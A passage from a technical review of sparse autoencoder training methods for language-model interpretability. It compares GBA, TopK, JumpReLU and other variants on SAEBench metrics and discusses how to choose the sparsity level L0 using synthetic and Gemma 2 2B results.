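| Top 10% | 3.66% | 3.17% | 242 | 209 |
| Top 25% | 1.46% | 1.27% | 241 | 210 |
| Top 50% | 0.73% | 0.63% | 241 | 208 |
| All | 0.37% | 0.32% | 244 | 211 |

The numbers barely change from row to row because almost all the consistent latents are in the top 10%, and the larger groups only add latents without a close match. The four rows therefore show a single result, which is about 240 consistent latents for GBA and 210 for TopK.

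This difference is probably not chance, since the shares for all latents varied by only about 0.01 percentage points between pairs. But it makes little practical difference, because more than 99.6% of latents have no close match in another run with either method. The 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found isn't directly comparable, because they used a looser threshold and about ten times as much training, both of which raise the figure.

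MCS allows many-to-one matches, unlike the one-to-one matching that Paulo and Belrose used, so five near copies of a latent in one run can all count as consistent by matching the same latent in the other run. A method that produces more duplicates can therefore score higher without learning more features reliably.

The L1 SAEs were generally more consistent than both. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on the top 0.3% and the top 0.05% of latents, ranked either by maximum activation or by Z-score. L1 did better than GBA in three of the four selections, and GBA led only among the top 0.05% by maximum activation (about 30 latents).

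The Z-score is the difference between a latent's largest and average outputs, divided by the standard deviation of its outputs. Chen and colleagues read a high score as a sign that the latent responds cleanly to one thing, but firing rarely also raises the score. A latent that fires with the same strength each time scores about 10 if it fires on 1% of tokens and about 32 if it fires on 0.1%.

GBA reconstructs as well as TopK and is slightly more consistent. L1 is more consistent than both but reconstructs worse.

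### What SAEBench measures

For interpretability, Chen and colleagues turned to SAEBench, a suite of tests that Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025. It includes explained variance and the alive fraction, which is the share of latents that ever fire. The other tests ask whether latents correspond to concepts that people recognise:

- Absorption concerns general latents with unexpected gaps. An SAE might have a latent for words that start with S, which fails to fire on "short" because a separate latent for "short" has taken over that information. The score measures how often this happens for first letters, and lower is better.
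- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to predict a property of the text, such as its language or a person's profession, from a few latents. High accuracy means that those few latents capture the property.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on deliberately biased data, for example data in which all doctors are male. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
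- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier per class, such as each profession. It switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether that classifier suffers more than the others.
- RAVEL edits latents to change one fact that the model associates with an entity, such as the country a city is in. The cause score measures whether that fact changes, the isolation score measures whether other facts stay the same, and the disentanglement score is the average of the two.

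Some of these tests are more reliable than others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each of several SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. From the spread in scores, he calculated the smallest reliable difference between two single runs, which was 0.004 for RAVEL disentanglement and 0.075 for RAVEL cause.

Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all. In his tests with 500 latents switched off, both scores fell during training, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On synthetic data with known features, SCR was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when many latents were switched off. He did not audit absorption, because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

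### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Chen and colleagues trained a GBA SAE with 66,000 latents on activations after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared it with six SAEs from SAEBench: standard L1, gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, and each of the smaller ones must also reconstruct the input on its own. The table gives GBA's scores at an L0 of 309.

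| Measure | GBA | Best of the other six | GBA's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.902 | 0.871 (gated) | 1 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.0041 | 0.0158 (Matryoshka) | 1 |
| Alive fraction | 0.970 | 0.918 (gated) | 1 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.779 | 0.778 (gated) | 1 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.737 | 0.764 (gated) | joint 3 |
| SCR | 0.296 | 0.332 (TopK) | 4 |
| TPP | 0.184 | 0.312 (Matryoshka) | 4 |
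| RAVEL cause | 0.694 | 0.749 (gated) | 6 |
| Sparse probing | 0.956 | 0.959 (gated) | 7 |

Several of these ranks mean little. GBA leads on isolation by 0.001. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.021 in isolation scores across five seeds for SAEs trained on the same layer. Those SAEs used rescaled activations and only 50 million tokens, so the spread for GBA could differ, but it would have to be far smaller for a lead of 0.001 to be meaningful.

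GBA's poor ranks are no more reliable. On RAVEL cause, it trails the best SAE by 0.055, less than the 0.075 gap that Chanin considers necessary. On sparse probing, all seven SAEs score near 0.96, within 0.003 of one another. Chanin's SAE scored 0.722 with one latent and 0.852 with five, so these higher scores probably come from probes with many more latents, where almost any SAE does well.

The ranks also change with L0. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with denser SAEs, GBA had an L0 of 695 and came first on sparse probing and sixth on isolation. At an L0 of 133, its SCR score fell to 0.107, the lowest of the seven. They suggest that GBA failed to capture the features this test needs because too many of its latents had very low targets.

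The differences in absorption, alive fraction and explained variance are larger and need a closer look.

### Absorption and living latents

GBA's absorption score is about a quarter of the Matryoshka SAE's and less than a sixth of TopK's. This is surprising because absorption happens between general and specific features. Matryoshka SAEs were designed to separate these, while GBA has no mechanism for doing so.

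An SAE could also get a low score trivially, for instance if it had no good first-letter latents. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues tested how well the best latents predict a word's first letter. The F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with less than 0.5 for standard SAEs in earlier work, which makes a trivial explanation less likely. But the earlier figures come from a different paper, so they don't show how the six SAEs in the table would do on the same test.

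Absorption also varies widely within one method. The JumpReLU SAE scored 0.0424 at an L0 of 305 and 0.0052 at an L0 of 605, where GBA scored 0.0044. GBA's large advantage over JumpReLU at the lower L0 therefore almost disappears at the higher one.

The alive fraction follows more directly from the method, since the rule raises the bias of any latent that stays inactive. At an L0 of 309, 3% of GBA's latents were dead, compared with 13% for TopK. At low L0, GBA had more dead latents than TopK, with 28% at an L0 of 133 compared with TopK's 9% at an L0 of 173. The rule also keeps raising an inactive latent's bias until the latent fires, whether or not it fires on a feature.

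### Explained variance and the borrowed baselines

GBA's lead in explained variance on Gemma is hard to reconcile with the results on Qwen, where Chen and colleagues trained both GBA and TopK themselves and found them about equal. On Gemma, GBA explains 90.2% of the variance with 309 active latents, while TopK explains 85.9% with 334. In the comparison at higher L0, TopK needed 656 active latents to reach 90.6%, and BatchTopK needed 696 to reach 90.2%. GBA thus appears to explain about as much variance with less than half as many active latents.

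The two experiments used different models and kinds of activation, and GBA may suit Gemma better. The experiments also differ in that, on Gemma, Chen and colleagues trained only the GBA SAE and took the other six results from SAEBench. They state that those SAEs used the same data and language model, but the comparison doesn't list their widths or the number of training tokens. A wider dictionary or longer training would raise explained variance under any sparsity rule. GBA also rescales every input to length 1, so its explained variance may not measure quite the same quantity as the others.

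The L0 values in the main comparison also differ, ranging from 305 for JumpReLU to 469 for the standard SAE. The gated SAE, which is closest to GBA on several measures, had 409. More active latents should help reconstruction, so this counts in GBA's favour on explained variance, but its effect on the other measures is less predictable.

Retraining TopK and BatchTopK on Gemma with the same data, width and number of tokens as GBA would resolve most of this uncertainty. Until then, the tie on Qwen is better evidence of how well GBA reconstructs than the Gemma comparison.

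### Independent tests

There seems to be no independent test of GBA so far, although one may exist outside the research literature. *C²R* (2026), which adds a consistency penalty to BatchTopK to reduce absorption, later used SAEBench to compare the resulting method with TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE, but not with GBA. Its SAEs have 60 to 120 active latents, which is below the lowest L0 that Chen and colleagues reached on Gemma.

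SynthSAEBench would be a good first benchmark for further tests of GBA. Chanin describes its synthetic features as hierarchical and widely varying in frequency, both of which the recovery theorem excludes. Tests on it wouldn't need noisy substitutes such as RAVEL or SCR. The benchmark also scores whether each latent fires on the right inputs, which neither FRR nor MCS measures. Its usual settings activate 0.4% to 1.1% of the latents, close to the 0.2% to 1.1% that GBA reached on Gemma, so the low-L0 problem need not rule GBA out.

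## Which sparsity level is the right one

Under every training rule, someone has to choose L0, whether directly, through a coefficient or through a set of target frequencies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong directions. Plots of error against L0 suggest instead that any low value is as legitimate as another and only makes reconstruction somewhat worse.

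### Too few active latents

Their smallest example has two perpendicular features, $v_1$ and $v_2$, both of size 1 when present. Only $v_1$ occurs on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The true L0, the average number of features present per input, is therefore 1.2. The SAE has two latents, no biases and the same weights for encoding and decoding, and it may activate only one latent per input.

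If the latents point exactly along $v_1$ and $v_2$, the SAE can reconstruct only one of the features when both are present. If the first latent instead points along $0.6v_1 + 0.4v_2$, rescaled to length 1, the reconstruction is worse for an input with only $v_1$, where it gives $0.69v_1 + 0.46v_2$, but much better for an input with both, where it gives $1.15v_1 + 0.77v_2$.

| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error, true latents | Squared error, mixed latent |
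|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ alone | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

An even better wrong dictionary has one latent along $v_1$ and the other along $v_1 + v_2$, which gives zero error. Here $v_1 + v_2$ could be considered a reasonable unit, because $v_2$ never occurs alone. But the mixed latent also lowers the error when $v_1$ alone, $v_2$ alone and both together are equally common. Excluding empty inputs, the average error is then 0.33 with the true latents and 0.13 with the mixed one.

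Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the argument to any number of features. Start with a TopK SAE whose latents all point exactly along their features, and turn latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. The error then changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\, \Pr(E)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, m_i m_j \mid E \,\right],$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the sizes of the two features, and $E$ is the event that latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present but its own latent misses the top K. Sizes are positive, so the error falls whenever $E$ can happen. Some pair of features meets this condition as soon as any input contains more than K features.

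This proof predicts positive mixing between features that occur together, even if they are statistically independent, but the experiments gave a different result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. They started a BatchTopK SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. When one feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, the latents for those four picked up a positive amount of that feature. With a correlation of −0.4 they picked up a negative amount, and with no correlation they picked up none.

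The decoder bias, which the proof leaves out, probably explains the difference. It can supply the average missing amount of feature $j$ on every input. The rate of change then becomes $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, r_j)$, where $f_i$ is the output of latent $i$ and $r_j$ is the amount still missing along feature $j$. BatchTopK drops feature $j$ when it is too weak for the shared threshold, regardless of what else the input contains, so this covariance is about zero for independent features. For features that occur together less often than chance, the covariance and the mixing are both negative.

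Negative mixing could be the more serious problem in language, where most concepts are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Even a small shortfall in L0 can cause mixing. In the five-feature example, mixing grew steadily as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

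### Reconstruction error at low L0

A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true features did, although the trained SAEs' latents hardly resembled any feature.

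So a training method that found exactly the right dictionary would look bad on a plot of error against L0, at least when L0 is below the true value. This makes such plots unreliable for ranking methods at low L0, because a lower error could come from better directions, more mixing, or both. The method with the lower error doesn't necessarily have the worse dictionary, since both methods face the same pressure to mix.

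Many published comparisons may fall in this range. For example, the BatchTopK comparison by Bussmann and colleagues on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B stopped at an L0 of 64, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right L0 for that layer at 200 to 250.

### Too many active latents

When L0 is too high, reconstruction error no longer distinguishes the true feature directions from wrong ones. In the two-feature example, if both latents can fire on every input, latents along $v_1 - 0.2v_2$ and $v_2 - 0.2v_1$ can reconstruct everything perfectly. To produce $v_1$ alone, the SAE adds 1.04 times the first direction and 0.21 times the second. The true directions do no better, so minimizing reconstruction error does not favour them. This solution needs two active latents to reconstruct a single feature, so a stricter limit would rule it out.

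In the test with 50 features, an L0 of 18 produced mixed latents of this general kind, but many latents were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and those for common features were affected most. Setting L0 too high therefore did less damage than setting it too low, at least in this example.

### A proxy for the right L0

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. Their proxy is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions:

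$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left| \cos(d_i, d_j) \right| .$$

If two latents for perpendicular features each have a component of 0.3 along the same third feature, the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.09. A feature that leaks into many latents raises the cosine between many pairs at once. To use the proxy, a researcher trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the L0 where $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest.

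This worked well on synthetic data. The minimum stayed close to the true L0 of 11 when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions. An SAE with only 25 latents should learn the 25 most common features, which have a combined L0 of 7.6, and the minimum moved there. Even at that L0, the latents contained some of the features that had no latent of their own.

The signal could be faint in a real model. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B already have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017, so if every latent had a component of 0.1 along one common feature, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would rise by only about 11%. The proxy also assumes that true features are close to perpendicular. If related concepts have similar directions, the dictionary with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ may not be the most accurate.

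Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to adjust L0 automatically during training to minimize the proxy. This worked on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The proxy is nearly flat just above the right L0, and changes in L0 affect it only after many steps. If L0 drops too low, even temporarily, the SAE can get permanently stuck in a bad solution, so they recommend starting with a high L0 and lowering it slowly. Makhzani and Frey also lowered K during training, but to prevent dead latents.

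### Gemma 2 2B and sparse probing

To check the idea on language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many L0 values. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, and on a billion for layer 12 of Gemma. They then compared the proxies with sparse probing results on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Each classifier uses only 16 latents (written K = 16, which is unrelated to the K of TopK).

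Probing scores peaked at an L0 of about 200 in both of the 500-million-token experiments. An alternative proxy, which measures how strongly inputs project onto the directions of latents that should be inactive, rose steeply just below that level. On Llama it had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma it was almost flat from about 200 upwards, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use the "elbow", the point just before the steep rise. They call the proxy an imperfect guide, mainly useful for avoiding an L0 that is clearly too low.

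The alternative proxy gave 200 to 250 as the right L0 for BatchTopK on layer 12. Most of the public SAEs in the paper's sample from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, have an L0 below 100. The paper concludes that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

I find the evidence for a problem at very low L0 convincing, but the probing peak is weaker support for the mixing explanation. A latent that fires too rarely misses inputs that contain its feature, and one that fires too often gives false positives. Either error hurts a classifier that reads the latent, even if the latent's direction is correct, so probing scores would peak at some intermediate L0 with or without mixing. The steep rise in the proxy at about the same L0 is better evidence that the directions themselves are wrong.

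### How thresholds change with L0

JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs reach a higher L0 in different ways. On Gemma, BatchTopK's global threshold fell as L0 rose, as expected, since a lower threshold lets more latents fire. JumpReLU's thresholds started much lower, and both their average and their spread increased with L0.

The thresholds can rise even as more latents fire, because a latent's cut-off for firing is $\theta_i - b_i$ and the encoder biases rose with L0 as well. If a threshold goes up by 0.1 and the bias by 0.3, the cut-off falls by 0.2 and the latent fires more often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise suspect that the higher thresholds partly offset the higher biases.

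BatchTopK's encoder biases varied much more between latents than JumpReLU's, probably because they have to compensate for a threshold that all latents share. JumpReLU can adjust each latent's threshold instead, which may explain its better probing scores at high L0.

The distribution of projections also hints at which L0 is right. In a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 200, most inputs projected only weakly onto most dictionary directions, as they should if the latents are clean. At an L0 of 750, most projections were even closer to zero, but a separate hump of large ones appeared. This hump is why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

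The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds, though. The JumpReLU SAEs followed Anthropic's recipe, whose sparsity penalty also affects the weights and biases, and they used a different learning rate.

### Settling at the true L0

In the 50-feature test, JumpReLU SAEs tended to reach the right L0 without being set to it. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the sparsity coefficient, L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of values. L1 SAEs reportedly do the same on synthetic data, and more consistently.

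This can happen in the one-latent examples, where an L1 penalty gives a cut-off of $\lambda/2$ and an L0 penalty gives one of $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Suppose that every feature, when present, has a size between 0.8 and 1.2, and that interference never exceeds 0.1. Any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.8 then selects exactly the right latents, so any $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 1.6 works for L1, and any $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.64 works for L0.

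The plateau depends on the gap between interference and the weakest features. If feature sizes range continuously down to the level of the interference, every change in the cut-off adds or removes activations, so L0 never levels off. Language models seem closer to this case. The L1 grid described earlier targeted L0 values from 50 to 820 with only a fivefold range of coefficients, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could train JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma at L0 values well away from 200. Researchers therefore can't rely on the penalty to find the right L0 for a real model.

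### Recovery on a larger synthetic model

*SynthSAEBench*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, tests recovery under harder conditions. Its data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with a true L0 of 34. The features differ widely in frequency, some are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only when its more general parent does. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

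Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE at matched L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each. They measured recovery by the average cosine similarity between latents and features after one-to-one matching, and by an F1 score for whether each latent fires on the inputs that contain its best-matching feature.

Good reconstruction did not guarantee good feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery on both measures despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the lowest error but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained even more variance but their recovery got worse, apparently because they used the overlap between features to fit the data. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had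 similar error and recovery.

The best F1 score any method reached at any L0 was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear classifiers trained on the true labels. Some of that gap may come from the cut-offs rather than the directions, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used labelled data to choose the cut-off that maximised each classifier's F1 score, whereas an SAE has to set its cut-offs without labels.

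Raising L0 increased recall, the share of a feature's occurrences on which its latent fires, and lowered precision, the share of the latent's firings that are correct. Suppose a feature occurs on 100 of 10,000 inputs. A latent that fires on 80 of those and no others has an F1 score of 0.89. Lowering its cut-off until it fires on 130 inputs, 98 of them correctly, reduces the score to 0.85. The best cut-off lies between these two and differs from latent to latent, but changing L0 usually moves many cut-offs in the same direction.

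For experiments at a single sparsity level, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an L0 of 25, which they considered good for most of the SAEs. This is below the true value of 34, as expected when the dictionary has room for only a quarter of the features.

The synthetic data are still a simplification. All features are linear directions by construction, and nobody knows which settings for hierarchy, correlation and overlap would match the features of a language model.

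### Interpretability and steering

People can also judge an SAE by how well it works for a task such as steering. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues asked whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering. They used the 90 SAEs described earlier as an example of tuning the coefficient. These were of five kinds (standard, gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU), had about 16,000 latents each, and covered Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-3B.

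They scored interpretability by how well a language model's description of a latent predicted when it fires. For steering, they added a latent's dictionary direction to the model's activations while it answered an instruction. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

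$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

so a text that fails completely on any one of these counts as a complete failure.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau_b$, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Across all 90 SAEs, $\tau_b$ was 0.298. In about 65% of pairs without ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering. The agreement depended on L0, as the table shows. The $p$-value is the probability of getting a $\tau_b$ at least this far from zero if the two rankings were unrelated.

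| Approximate L0 | $\tau_b$ | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Only the result at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. Each row covers just 15 SAEs, five for each language model, so differences between the models could account for part of that result. If one model is both easier to steer and easier to interpret, the two rankings will agree even if the SAEs don't contribute to the agreement.

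Wang and colleagues then kept only latents that strongly changed the model's next-token probabilities when amplified. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, still low on a scale that ends at 2. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage improvement in steering score was −0.07, not clearly different from zero. They interpret this as the link between interpretability and usefulness disappearing. But the result doesn't rule out a link between interpretability and the final steering score, because percentage improvement depends on the starting score, and an SAE that already steers well has less room to improve.

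These correlations compare SAEs within each sparsity level, so they can't show which L0 is best for steering. They do suggest that an automatic interpretability score is a poor way to choose an SAE for steering when L0 is in the hundreds.

### Whether real activations have one right L0

The synthetic experiments and the Gemma results both show that L0 affects more than reconstruction error, that a very sparse SAE can be worse even if its few active latents look tidy, and that low error doesn't prove a dictionary is good. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso produced most of this evidence, so it is less independent than it seems.

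Other results favour a lower L0. In the studies described earlier, raising K made TopK SAEs less sensitive to rare features and made BatchTopK latents harder to characterise. A researcher who wants to interpret individual latents may therefore prefer a lower L0 than one who wants to use 16 latents to detect a property of the text.

A true L0 also requires a definite list of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the activation at the token "Canada" as a sum of features such as "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". An SAE with a latent for each of these would need four active latents, one with a latent for North American countries would need three, and one with a latent for Canada might need fewer. The researcher writes the list of features for synthetic data, but in a language model the width of the dictionary and the training data help determine which of these descriptions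 the SAE learns.

There is probably no single right L0 for real activations, even at one layer. The best value depends on the dictionary's width and what it is used for, and it can differ between latents and between inputs. A lower limit is easier to defend. For a dictionary of about 32,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the probing results make an L0 far below 200 hard to justify, while setting L0 too high does little harm with JumpReLU and more with BatchTopK.
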